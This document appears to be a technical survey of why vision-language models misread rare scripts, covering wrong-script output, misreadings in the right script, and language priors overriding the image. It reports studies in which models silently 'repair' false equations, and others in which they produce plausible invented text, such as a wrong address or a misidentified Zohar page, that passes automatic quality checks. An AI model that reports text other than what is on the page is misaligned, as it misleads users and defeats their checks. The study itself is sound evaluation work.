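For OCR, the number of training images that show a script may matter more than the amount of text written in it. In the same study, GPT-4o converted typed Sundanese characters to Latin letters with a CER of 17%, Javanese with 28%, and Balinese with 33%. When it had to do the same from an image, all three rates exceeded 100%. GPT-4o had learned a good deal about these scripts as text but could not recognise them in pictures.

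### The same error at the level of language

A model can also fall back on a familiar language within a familiar script. People write Kazakh in Cyrillic in Kazakhstan, in Arabic script in China, and in Latin script in Turkey. For *KazakhOCR*, Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) created 7,219 artificial images of Kazakh text and tested three open-weight models on 200 images in each script. They asked each model to transcribe the text and name its language.

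The models correctly identified Kazakh in Arabic script in only 0.0–1.1% of cases, and usually labelled it Arabic, Farsi or Kurdish. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified every Cyrillic sample as Kazakh, so it could identify the language but not when it was written in Arabic script. Kazakh is a Turkic language and is not related to any of the three usual answers. Uyghur, which is also Turkic and uses Arabic script, was not among the most common answers.

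In Cyrillic, however, the other two models, Llama-3.2-11B and Gemma-3-12B, most often mistook Kazakh for Kyrgyz, a close relative that is much rarer online than Russian. Kazakh and Kyrgyz share some letters that Russian lacks, so here the models may have relied on visible features of the text.

The three models also transcribed Arabic script poorly, with CERs of 35.5% to 72.5%, compared with 15.0% for Tesseract's standard Arabic-script version. Gagnier and colleagues suggest that a model may insert words and letters from the language it identifies, but they did not test whether misidentifying the language caused the transcription errors.

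Results for Punjabi also suggest that a script's overall frequency is too coarse a measure. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) tested ten models on 375 multiple-choice questions about images, each written in Gurmukhi, Latin script and Shahmukhi, the Arabic-based script for Punjabi. Eight models did best in Gurmukhi, and accuracy in Shahmukhi was 7.7 points lower on average. The gap between a model's best and worst script ranged from about 4 to 16 points. Arabic script is far more common online than Gurmukhi, so the amount of Punjabi text in each script that a model was trained on probably matters more than the total amount of text in that script. However, the questions tested reasoning, so the results cannot show which script a model would use in a transcription.

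Singh and colleagues also varied the question's script independently of the script in the image. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy on images containing Gurmukhi varied by 55 points depending on the question's script. The reported gaps are all multiples of five points, which suggests that each condition had only about 20 questions. Still, the result raises the possibility that an instruction in Latin script makes Latin output more likely. GlotOCR Bench did not vary the script of its instruction, so it can't show how much this contributes to Latin's lead.

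### How to test the explanations

A proper test would estimate the effects of frequency, appearance and ancestry together. Suppose that model *m* sees an unfamiliar script *u*. For each familiar script *f*, the probability that the model writes *f* could take the form

P(f | u, m) ∝ exp(α log n(f, m) − β d(u, f) + γ r(u, f)).

Here n(f, m) is the amount of script *f* in the model's training data, d(u, f) is the visual distance between the two scripts, and r(u, f) is 1 if they are closely related and 0 otherwise. Researchers would fit α, β and γ to the models' replies. For example, a large β and a γ near zero would mean that models fall back on scripts that look similar, and that shared ancestry has no additional effect.

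The visual distance needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Roman and Meyer (2026), in *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised*, trained a neural network to turn an image of a character into a vector, so that characters with similar shapes have similar vectors. The distance between two characters is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. To compare whole scripts, the method finds the closest match in *f* for each character of *u* and averages the distances:

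D(u → f) = (1 / |u|) Σ min d(x, y),

where the sum runs over the characters *x* in *u*, the minimum is over the characters *y* in *f*, and |u| is the number of characters in *u*. Roman and Meyer average this with the distance in the other direction. The one-way version suits OCR better, because the model has to replace the characters on the page with ones it knows. It would need a correction for size, though, since Han has thousands of characters and will contain a fairly close match for almost anything.

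Roman and Meyer judge their measure partly by how well it reproduces known historical relationships between scripts. Choosing the version that scores best would favour one that places related scripts close together, which again risks confusing appearance with ancestry. Similarity ratings from people who can read neither of the scripts being compared would be a more independent check.

*Seeing the Unseen* (Zhang, de Lhoneux and Poelman, 2026) offers a simpler measure of how close written languages are. It uses how much of the image is ink, how many characters fit in a block of text, and how many code points make up each character. Among 41 languages in 23 scripts, Khmer was the closest to Tibetan and Burmese the most distant, although all three use scripts descended from Brahmi. This supports treating ancestry and appearance as separate variables. But the measure ignores the shapes of individual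 letters, so it can't identify lookalikes.

Invented alphabets would make the cleanest test images because they have no historical relatives or published transliterations. A designer could make some resemble Thai and others Latin. Researchers could also measure image gain, the increase in a token's probability when the model is given the image, which Karamolegkou and colleagues used on Ancient Greek. To test the effect of a script's frequency directly, researchers could train several small models that differ only in the amount of Devanagari in their training data, then give each one the same pages of Newa.

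## What if the model gets the script right but still cannot read it?

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replied in Thaana to all 100 Thaana images in GlotOCR Bench, but none of its transcriptions came within 5% of the true text. GPT-4.1 did the same with Khmer and Ethiopic. These are right-script misreadings, and Kargaran and colleagues' per-script results contain many more. The table shows some of the clearest cases, in percentages, and its last column gives the best score any model achieved on the same images.

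| Model | Script | Correct script | Nearly perfect | Best model, nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Thaana | 100 | 0 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | Khmer | 100 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ethiopic | 100 | 0 | 65 |
| olmOCR-2 | Telugu | 100 | 0 | 93 |
| olmOCR-2 | Georgian | 100 | 0 | 97 |
| GLM-OCR | Devanagari | 100 | 0.2 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Egyptian hieroglyphs | 99 | 0 | 0 |

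Poor images can't explain the first six rows, because another model could read at least some of them. Across the low-tier scripts, about 7% of replies were in the correct script and 2.3% were nearly perfect, so about two-thirds of the replies in the correct script were misreadings.

A model can score zero and still get some letters right. DeepSeek-OCR-2 hardly ever wrote in the correct script on the low tier, and its average character error rate (CER) there was 92.0% rather than 100%, presumably because some punctuation and digits still matched. GPT-4.1's average was 85.9%. If its wrong-script replies also averaged 92%, then its right-script replies, about an eighth of the total, averaged a little over 40%. Those right-script replies include scripts such as Tamil, which GPT-4.1 reads fairly well, so the error rate for the ones in Khmer and Ethiopic was probably higher. A transcription with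 that many errors is useless for most purposes, but it suggests that the model recognised some of the letters.

Identifying a script is easier than reading it. A model can identify Khmer from the general look of a line or from a few distinctive letters, but to transcribe the line it must identify nearly every letter. The same gap appears with Arabic, a script that all the models know. Thirteen of the fourteen models wrote Arabic script for at least 97% of the Arabic images, but the share they transcribed nearly perfectly ranged from 0.2% to 63.2%. Kargaran and colleagues attribute the errors to letters that look alike, optional marks, and differences between the many languages that use the script.

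### Why a wrong text in the right script is harder to notice

A person who reads neither Khmer nor Hindi can see that a reply in Devanagari doesn't match a page of Khmer. If the reply is wrong but in Khmer letters, comparing scripts won't reveal the error, whether a person or a program does it. Finding it takes a correct copy of the text or someone who reads Khmer.

Thuon and Theang (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand Low-Resource Khmer Documents?*, asked Gemini 3.1, ChatGPT 5.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to extract the text from a delivery label addressed to Svay Rieng, a province in south-eastern Cambodia. One model gave an address in front of Wat Phnom, a well-known temple in the capital. The address is plausible, but a courier who trusted it would go to the wrong city. Another model marked the address and the recipient's name as blurred, which is much more useful.

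The two researchers also asked three open-weight Qwen models 370 questions about 62 Cambodian invoices, receipts and quotations, and told them to answer "Unknown" when uncertain. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 51.9% correctly overall and 64.5% of those about numbers, dates and amounts of money. All three models scored zero on the 50 questions whose answers were in Khmer script. The scoring required an exact match, so one wrong vowel sign counted as much as an invented name. Still, a model with these scores can give the right total for an invoice but the wrong customer, and someone who checks only the total will miss the error.

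### What happens when the model is told the script

To test whether choosing the wrong script was the main obstacle, Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact characters in the image, each listed once in Unicode order. They excluded texts of fewer than ten characters, because the list would have given away too much of the answer. This left 149 scripts.

The share of nearly perfect transcriptions stayed the same for 125 scripts, rose for 21 and fell for three. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points. Coptic and Old Italic rose from almost zero to between 5% and 10%. The largest gain, more than 20 points, was for Han, which GPT-4.1 already identified 99.5% of the time. Han accounts for about a fifth of the total gain across all 149 scripts.

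The reason lies in what a list of characters can and can't do. Let p(c | x) be the probability that a model assigns to character *c* when it sees the shape *x*, and let S be the set of characters on the list. A model that made perfect use of the list would rule out everything else and rescale what remained:

P(c | x, S) = p(c | x) / Σ p(s | x),

where the sum runs over the characters *s* in S. Suppose that a model sees a rare Chinese character and gives it a probability of 30%, gives a common lookalike 60%, and spreads the other 10% over many characters. If the lookalike isn't on the list, the probability of the correct character rises to at least 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Now suppose that a model has no idea which Khmer letter it is looking at and considers all of them equally likely. A list of 25 letters leaves each with a probability of 4%, and the model is still guessing.

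This fits Kargaran and colleagues' explanation for Han. GPT-4.1 tended to write common characters in place of rare ones that look similar, and the list corrected these substitutions. Han has thousands of characters, so a list rules out far more wrong answers than it does for an alphabet of 30 letters. Results for Cyrillic and Thai also improved noticeably. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck for most rare scripts is that the model has never learned to recognise the characters.

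The experiment supports that conclusion, but it tested only one model, an older one. Also, because of the 5% cut-off, a hint that reduced the CER from 80% to 40% would have appeared to make no difference, so some of the 125 scripts counted as unchanged may have improved.

A hint could also make errors harder to notice. Without one, a model might transcribe an N'Ko text in Latin letters. If the hint makes it write the wrong N'Ko letters instead, its accuracy is still zero, but the reply looks right.

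Training a model on the script can enable it to read the text. *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) reports that a recogniser fine-tuned on Tigrinya, a language written in Ethiopic script, transcribed 97.2% of 5,000 printed samples without error. Unreadable letters therefore can't explain GPT-4.1's failure on Ethiopic.

### Mistakes in a half-known script

Devanagari is common enough that most models can read it to some extent, which makes it a good script for studying partial knowledge. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) tested ten systems on it. On clean artificial images of 100 Hindi sentences, all ten scored between 91 and 98 on chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short sequences of characters and words an output shares with the true text.

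Singh then classified the errors made on these images by three VLMs and EasyOCR, a traditional recogniser. A conjunct is a group of consonants merged into one shape, and a nukta is a dot that changes a consonant's sound. The total includes some categories that the table omits.

| System | Conjuncts | Nuktas | Vowel signs | Numerals | Lookalikes | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 3 | 4 | 13 | 69 | 73 | 197 |
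| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37 | 31 | 15 | 3 | 84 | 203 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 68 | 48 | 44 | 4 | 45 | 255 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 33 | 51 | 24 | 7 | 21 | 158 |

Conjuncts, nuktas and vowel signs account for 10% of EasyOCR's errors, 41% of Qwen2.5-VL's, 63% of Unlimited-OCR's and 68% of DeepSeek-OCR's. EasyOCR's errors were mostly in numerals and punctuation, where a mistake is often easy to see, such as a Western digit in a Hindi sentence. The VLMs more often misread part of a word, which can turn it into another real word. For example, the Hindi words दिन (*din*, "day") and दीन (*dīn*, "poor") differ only in the vowel sign. The lookalike column is less reliable than the others because many of its entries are punctuation differences, such as a full stop in place of the vertical bar that ends a Hindi sentence.

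The systems' scores diverged on 300 scans of words and short phrases from old printed Sanskrit. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.2, but GPT-5.5 fell to 58.5, about the same as EasyOCR. olmOCR-7B scored 40.5 and DeepSeek-OCR 10.4. Unlimited-OCR wrote on average four times as much text as the images contained. So a model can transcribe clean modern Devanagari almost perfectly and still fail on older print in the same script. Singh's comparison can't show what caused the drop, because the scans differ from the artificial images in language, length and print quality.

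### Rashi script and the famous book

A change of typeface alone can make a familiar script unfamiliar. Rashi script is a semi-cursive typeface that printers have used for rabbinic literature since the fifteenth century. It has the same letters and Unicode code points as ordinary square Hebrew, but many of the letters look quite different. Any Hebrew output is therefore in the right script, even if the model has badly misread the page.

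Source Library's *The Rashi Problem* (2026), an AI-assisted research note from a digital library of historical texts, describes how Google's Gemini Flash transcribed a 1558 edition of the Zohar, the central work of Jewish mysticism. The team checked page 8 against a reliable digital text. With an older prompt, the model had produced recognisable fragments of the passage with many wrong letters. Two wrong letters turned an Aramaic word for suffering into the Hebrew word for a girl. With a newer prompt, the model did worse, mistaking the print for handwriting and repeating a few modern Hebrew words that were not on the page.

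The project already had an automatic quality check. It converted each page's transcription and English translation into vectors that represent their meaning, and flagged the page if the similarity between them was below 0.80. Page 8 passed with a score of 0.884, slightly above the book's average of 0.868. The check flagged only 10 of the 536 pages it scored.

Source Library suggests the score was high because the model recognised the Zohar, and even the section, and then wrote plausible Zohar text in both the transcription and the translation. The evidence is mixed. The model identified the book and section correctly, and its English read like polished commentary although the Hebrew letters were garbled, so it probably filled gaps from memory. But it also confused individual letters, which suggests that it was working partly from the letters on the page. The check could have missed the errors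 even if the model had no memory of the book, since a faithful translation of a wrong transcription will agree with it.

The next day, the team told a version of Gemini 3 Flash that the page was in Rashi script, not square Hebrew. The output was much better: coherent Aramaic with the right vocabulary, though it still had wrong words and missing phrases. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, naming the script had done almost nothing for most scripts. Perhaps it helped here because the model already knew the language and the alphabet and only needed to match new shapes to them. Naming the script may also have helped the model recall the Zohar, and a test on such a famous text can't separate the two explanations.

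In *DictaRashi*, Shmidman, Taurog and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of memory by showing models one line at a time. A line has about ten words, which gives a model much less context for recognising a passage. The test has 1,120 lines from 14 newly scanned pages. In November 2026, they ran eight current models on it without mentioning the typeface in the prompt.

| Model | CER (%) | Word error rate (%) |
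|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.90 | 8.46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.85 | 9.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.42 | 11.81 |
| Qwen4 Max | 7.50 | 21.96 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 10.20 | 24.92 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.70 | 32.42 |
| Grok 4.7 | 14.60 | 37.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.30 | 38.74 |

The best current models can evidently read Rashi script, since they could hardly achieve such low error rates on isolated lines from memory. Others still get about one word in three wrong. A version of Tesseract that the researchers trained on more than a million corrected lines did best, with a CER of 0.86%. Tesseract's official Hebrew versions had CERs above 33%, because they read Rashi letters as the square letters they resemble. Traditional recognisers can therefore also misread a page even when they get the script right.

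A misreading can also change the subject of a text. In Source Library's *Benchmarking AI OCR on 232,000 Pages of Bhutanese Buddhist Manuscripts* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite transcribed a page of astrology in cursive Tibetan as a ritual manual for controlling the weather. The vocabulary was coherent and suitably Buddhist. This was a single page with no correct transcription to compare against, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 89.4% of the characters.

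### Can a model work out a script by reasoning?

People can sometimes decipher a script they have never learned, given enough clues. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (Shih, Lin and Hsieh, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five puzzles from school linguistics competitions, which contain enough examples for a solver to deduce how the writing works. Three of the scripts, Mandombe, Avoiuli and Ditema tsa Dinoko, have no Unicode encoding. The researchers replaced each symbol with a numbered placeholder and gave the models either a labelled picture of the symbols, a written description of each one, or neither.

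The models did poorly on all three scripts. On Avoiuli, where each symbol stands for one syllable, they took a sensible approach but could not identify every syllable. None of them realised that a symbol and its mirror image were the same. In the other two scripts, parts of a symbol change its pronunciation, and the models made no real progress. Pictures sometimes made their reasoning worse.

Much of the trouble was in seeing the symbols. In a separate test, each model described the symbols in up to 35 words and then tried to match its own descriptions to the picture. GPT-4o matched 40.0% correctly, Claude 31.3% and Gemini 13.4%. The models often confused left with right and top with bottom.

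Results with Malayalam, a widely used Indian script, show how much prior knowledge matters. Shih and colleagues gave the models the puzzle in ordinary Malayalam text, and all three solved it almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the letters with placeholders, GPT-4o and Gemini did much worse, and Claude did well only with the picture. The models struggled in either format with Meroitic, an ancient script from what is now Sudan.

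These models are now about two years old, and five puzzles are too few to generalise from, so we can learn little from the study about what the best current models could do. A page to be transcribed also has fewer clues than a puzzle, because it has no sample words with their sounds or meanings.

Later work at Source Library shows that extra reasoning can stop a model from repeating itself without making its reading reliable. On a handwritten Hebrew page from a book of magic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 10,117 characters, most of them a repeated divine name. With its reasoning mode on, it wrote 1,009 characters of coherent instructions, and the team concluded that it was now reading the page. But its text opens with a clay vessel. Gemini 3 Flash, which the team also credits with a clean reading, opens the same numbered item with a disc of pure silver, so at least one of the two readings must be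 wrong.

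## How can knowledge of language override what is on the page?

The language model inside a vision-language model (VLM) has learned from large amounts of text which letters and words tend to follow one another. These expectations, called its language prior, help when a letter is smudged, because the surrounding words often leave only one sensible reading. They can also lead the model to write likely text in place of the text on the page.

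### How a VLM writes each token

The vectors from the image encoder describe small patches of the picture. A component called the projector converts them into the form that the language model uses for text. Shu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, write the probability of the next token as

p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where V stands for the image vectors, T for the instruction, and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ for the tokens that the model has already written.

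The model predicts each token from the image vectors and the earlier tokens together. Nothing in the design gives the image more weight when the two favour different tokens, so the balance depends on training. Most training text is coherent, so the likely word is usually the printed one, and training rarely penalises a model for relying on its knowledge of language.

The earlier tokens also affect the choice of script, because in ordinary text the letter after a Devanagari letter is nearly always Devanagari too. Suppose a model assigns Devanagari a slightly higher probability than Gujarati for the first letter on a page, and writes the Devanagari one. For the second letter, the image might favour Gujarati by ten to one, but if the first letter favours Devanagari by fifty to one, the combined odds are five to one for Devanagari. These numbers are only illustrative and treat the two sources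 of evidence as independent, but they show how one early choice could decide the script of a whole page.

### What the vocabulary offers a rare script

Many models can in principle write any script, even one with no tokens of its own. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, represents each character as one to four bytes. To build a byte-level vocabulary, developers start with the 256 possible byte values and add tokens for byte sequences that occur often in a sample of text. A common English word gets a single token, but a letter from a rare script may get none, in which case the model has to write it byte by byte.

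The Gujarati letter *ga* is encoded as the bytes E0 AA 97 (in base 16), and the Devanagari *ga* as E0 A4 97. A model that has only single-byte tokens for Gujarati must get all three bytes right to write the letter, and a mistake in the second can produce the Devanagari letter instead. If the model had a 95% chance of getting each byte right, it would have an 86% chance of getting the whole letter right.

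This is a disadvantage, but it probably doesn't explain most failures. GPT-4.1, for example, could write Khmer letters but not identify them reliably. Karamolegkou and colleagues counted 4,197 tokens compatible with Arabic in the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL-2B and only 769 compatible with Greek. Yet the model's median character error rate (CER) was higher on Arabic (17.6%) than on Ancient Greek (8.0%). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that a shortage of tokens was the main obstacle. Nobody appears to have measured how much byte-by-byte spelling adds to the errors on rare scripts.

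### Copying text that makes no sense

One way to measure the influence of the prior is to print text that breaks the rules of the language and see whether a model copies it. Karamolegkou and colleagues did this with artificial pages of Ancient Greek and Arabic prose. They rearranged whole words in one test and letters in the other, which mostly produced non-words. They scored each output against the altered text, so a model that copied the page would not be penalized for the changes. The table gives the median change in CER, in percentage points, between the original text and the most heavily altered version.

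| System | Word order, Greek | Word order, Arabic | Letters, Greek | Letters, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | −0.01 | −0.38 | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| Kraken | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.17 | 1.65 | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.35 | 1.02 | 42.45 | 26.24 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.44 | 1.24 | 16.85 | 10.55 |

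Changing the word order had little effect on any system. Scrambling the letters raised the error of the five VLMs by 10.6 to 42.5 points, compared with 2.5 to 6.1 for the two traditional recognisers. The VLMs evidently depend much more on familiar spellings than on familiar word order. The recognisers probably got worse because their networks also take in neighbouring parts of the line and can learn common letter sequences.

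A higher error rate doesn't prove that a model was correcting the text. The researchers acknowledge that VLMs may just be worse at reading unusual sequences of letters. Arabic letters also change shape when they move within a word, although the researchers found that this didn't consistently explain the errors.

The mistakes on scanned books are better evidence of correction. When the VLMs got the letters of a word wrong, they wrote another real word 27% of the time in Greek and 45% in Arabic. The figures were 17% and 22% for Kraken, and 21% and 34% for Tesseract.

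In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced the words on 112 English pages with random strings of capital and small letters, so that the systems could get no help from language. DeepSeek-OCR can represent a page with different numbers of vectors, and its Tiny mode uses the fewest. The table shows precision in per cent for some of the systems.

| System | Ordinary English | Random letters |
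|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9 | 61.7 |
| dots.ocr | 97.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4 | 80.0 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (traditional) | 94.4 | 89.5 |

The comparison with traditional OCR uses only PaddleOCR-v5, because the other traditional system failed to find the lines of text on either set of pages. Among the VLMs, MonkeyOCR-3B did far better on random letters than the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so VLMs don't have to rely heavily on knowledge of language.

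Milder changes produced recognisable corrections. DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already", but it turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into the wrong word, "expected".

Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from language and not from vision. No language model could reproduce a page it had never seen without information from the image. Random text is also harder to compress. A letter chosen at random from 52 carries log₂ 52, or 5.7, bits of information, while a letter of ordinary English carries roughly one, by the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate. A few vectors may therefore hold enough detail to identify English words but not random strings. Results improve with more vectors, which supports this explanation and suggests that the prior has most influence when the model gets little usable detail from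 the image.

Most OCR benchmarks can't reveal a model's dependence on its knowledge of language. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, notes that benchmarks consist largely of clean, modern documents in ordinary language. A model can score higher on them by getting better at predicting text, but relying on prediction may cause errors on badly damaged pages.

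### How often models correct a word

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 systems on 1,455 artificial pages in English, Chinese and Korean, after changing about 5% of the characters. They shuffled the letters inside some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replaced letters with lookalikes ("stsndord"), or replaced them with random ones. They didn't shuffle Chinese, which has no spaces between words. On the English pages, word error rates rose by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose VLMs, 0.1 to 3.4 points for VLMs that specialise in OCR, and less than 0.8 points for traditional systems.

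On shuffled English words, 58.6% of olmOCR-2's errors and 31.3% of Qwen3-VL-4B's restored the original spelling, but none of Gemini 3 Flash's or the traditional systems' did. These figures are shares of errors. The paper sometimes describes them as shares of all shuffled words, but the overall error rates are too low for that. olmOCR-2 got only 4.8% of the shuffled words wrong, so it restored the original spelling in about 2.8% of all shuffled words.

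Most of the extra errors were in unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on these words rose from 0.40% on the original pages to 2.93% on the pages with shuffled words, while Gemini 3 Flash's rate hardly changed, from 0.35% to 0.41%. Errors would spread this way if each mistake made the next one more likely. Lee and colleagues didn't check whether the extra errors came mainly after the altered words, which would be a simple test of this explanation.

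Their instruction asked only for all the text in the image, without saying whether to give the printed spelling or the intended one. When they told two Qwen models to copy mistakes exactly, the added error fell by roughly a third to a half, so the unclear instruction explains part of the behaviour. Using a larger model didn't help, since Qwen3-VL-30B lost about as much accuracy on altered text as the 8B version.

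### Misreporting a character that the model can read

A scrambled page doesn't show whether a model misread the letters or read them correctly and wrote something else. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, distinguished the two by assembling false handwritten equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, from recorded pen strokes. If a model transcribed this as 37 × 9 = 333, which is correct arithmetic, they counted it as a repair.

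A model that often confuses 5 with 3 would make some repairs by accident. The researchers therefore used each model's other mistakes to estimate how many accidental repairs to expect (E), and compared this with the number observed (O). Ten open-weight models each read 300 false equations three times and made 431 repairs in total, against 42 expected. For nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for O/E lay entirely above 2, the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Repairs made up 0.9% to 8.0% of readings, depending on the model.

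Two recent commercial models also passed the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs, against 4.0 expected, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly passed with 11, against 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, against 2.9 expected, which was too few to be conclusive.

In another test, the researchers placed the same image of a handwritten digit in two equations. The arithmetic supported the written digit in one and a different digit in the other. When the ten open-weight models transcribed the whole equation, they wrote the different digit 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points more often where the arithmetic supported it. When they had to report only the digit, the effect shrank to between 0.0 and 4.4 points. Some models reported the written digit correctly and then changed it in the equation within the same reply, which happened in up to 13.7% of replies where the arithmetic supported another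 digit.

When the models received false equations as typed text, they corrected them in at most 0.7% of cases, so a general tendency to fix bad arithmetic can't explain the corrections they made when reading images. The models could usually read the digit and usually copy a false equation, but they sometimes failed when they had to do both from an image.

The order of the two answers also mattered. The surrounding arithmetic affected the model's report of the digit by at most 3.3 points when the model gave the digit first, and by 0.9 to 12.1 points when it wrote the equation first. What a model has already written can evidently change how it reports the same ink, and the same process could keep a transcription in the wrong script once it has started in that script.

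The effect was less consistent on poorer images. With simulated scanning damage, seven of the ten models passed the threshold, while the researchers had required eight for the test as a whole.

### What happens inside the model

Lee and colleagues examined the activations in Qwen3-VL-4B, the numbers each layer produces for the next, by highlighting one word on each of 500 English pages and asking the model to read it. The model gave the original spelling instead of the one on the page for 4.9% of words with shuffled letters and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters. It never did so for random letters, which offer no clue to the original. Among shuffled words, it corrected those of four to six letters most often, at 8% to 10%, and never corrected those of eight or more.

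Lee and colleagues compared the activations for the original and altered spellings of each word. The activations were almost identical through the first third of the layers and then diverged. Of the 20 corrections to shuffled words, 19 occurred in the quarter of cases where the final-layer activations had diverged least. The researchers conclude that similarity in the final layer determines whether the model corrects a word. But the similarity may instead be a result of the correction. The final layer determines the model's output, so its activations should look similar whenever the model is about to write the original word.

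Attention measures how strongly the model draws on each part of the input. In most of the layers examined, it was higher for shuffled words than for the originals, so the model did not simply skip the shuffled words.

By contrast, Shu and colleagues found that in photographs of signs, labels and other everyday text, the wrong token had less of an advantage over the right one in layers with more attention on the text. The correlation ranged from −0.68 to −0.80 across two models and three benchmarks. Mixing a tenth of the activations from the layer with the most attention on the text into the final layer raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on the researchers' own test from 48.3 to 53.8 out of 100. This is some evidence that the balance between image and language affects the answer, although the gain is modest.

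That test contains 1,740 questions, many about numbers, incomplete words and rare words. GPT-4o scored 45.3 and people scored 96.8. In one of the researchers' examples, models read a sign altered to say "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL". The test also includes faint and partly hidden text, so ordinary misreadings account for some of the gap.

### Measuring how much a token depends on the image

For a token *t*, Karamolegkou and colleagues define image gain as

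gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt).

One test runs the model's own transcription back through the model twice, once with the image and once without, so the earlier tokens are the same both times. A token's gain is the amount by which the image raises its log-probability. A gain of zero means the image made no difference. With natural logarithms, a gain of 1 means the image made the token about 2.7 times more likely.

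A token can have a low gain even when the model used the image. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token with a probability of 80% without the image can gain at most 0.22. Correct tokens in Greek had median gains of only 0.45 to 1.12, because the preceding text had already made many of them easy to predict.

The researchers measured the gain of three kinds of error in three models. The table gives the medians. "Minor variant" means the right letter with a wrong accent or a similar small difference.

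| Model | Greek, minor variant | Greek, different word | Greek, Latin letters | Arabic, minor variant | Arabic, different word | Arabic, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4.10 | 2.31 | 1.48 | 0.19 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 5.67 | 4.44 | 3.53 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 5.14 | 3.46 | 2.50 | 1.41 |

If a model's language prior were simply overpowering the image, wrong tokens would have low gains, meaning that the image barely raised their probability. olmOCR-2 fits this explanation when it replaces one Greek word with another, because the median gain was 0.17 and the image made the wrong word only about 1.2 times more likely. Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't fit it, because its wrong Greek words depended on the image more than its minor variants did. Two models can therefore make the same kind of fluent mistake for different reasons.

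Latin letters in Greek text are the clearest exception. Their median gains of 4.1 to 5.7 mean that the image made them about 60 to 290 times more likely. Without the image, a token with such a gain would have had a probability below 2%, so the language prior alone would hardly ever have produced it. In one example, the name Παῦλος ("Paul") came out as ΠάULO. Greek and Latin share many letter shapes, and the researchers infer that the models were responding to the shapes on the page but confusing them. The traditional recognisers for Greek also swapped some letters between the two alphabets, which supports a visual explanation.

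Latin text elsewhere on the page may also have contributed to these gains. The scans came from scholarly editions, many with notes in Latin, and those notes may have made Latin letters more likely in the Greek.

When models substituted Latin letters for Arabic ones, the median gains from the image were only 0.2 to 1.4, and in two of the models the Latin letters were almost as likely without it. One explanation is that a model that has written one Latin letter is likely to write another, whatever the image contains. The probabilities with and without the image both take the earlier letters into account, so the later letters would show little gain. But these substitutions made up at most 0.2% of any system's errors in Arabic, and the medians may be based on very few tokens.

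The results conflict, so a single remedy is unlikely. The methods Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to increase the image's influence often helped in one language and hurt in the other.

### When a stronger prior would help

People can read badly garbled writing by using their knowledge of words. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested whether VLMs can do the same. They cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed one half over the other, in red and green. Ten native speakers of the relevant language read everything correctly.

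No model identified more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly. GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, about 20%, after the prompt explained how the researchers made the images. Telling the models that each Chinese image showed a four-character idiom didn't consistently help, even though this ruled out nearly every other combination of characters. Claude Opus 4.1 got none right with that prompt.

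A model that relied too heavily on language should have named plausible idioms, and given a few recognisable strokes, it should have named the right one more often. But many of the answers were unrelated to the image or incoherent. The researchers conclude that the models instead lack prior knowledge of how strokes and parts combine into characters. Knowing which words are likely doesn't help a model much if it can't match the shapes in the image to any of them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score much higher.

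### From known scripts to unknown ones

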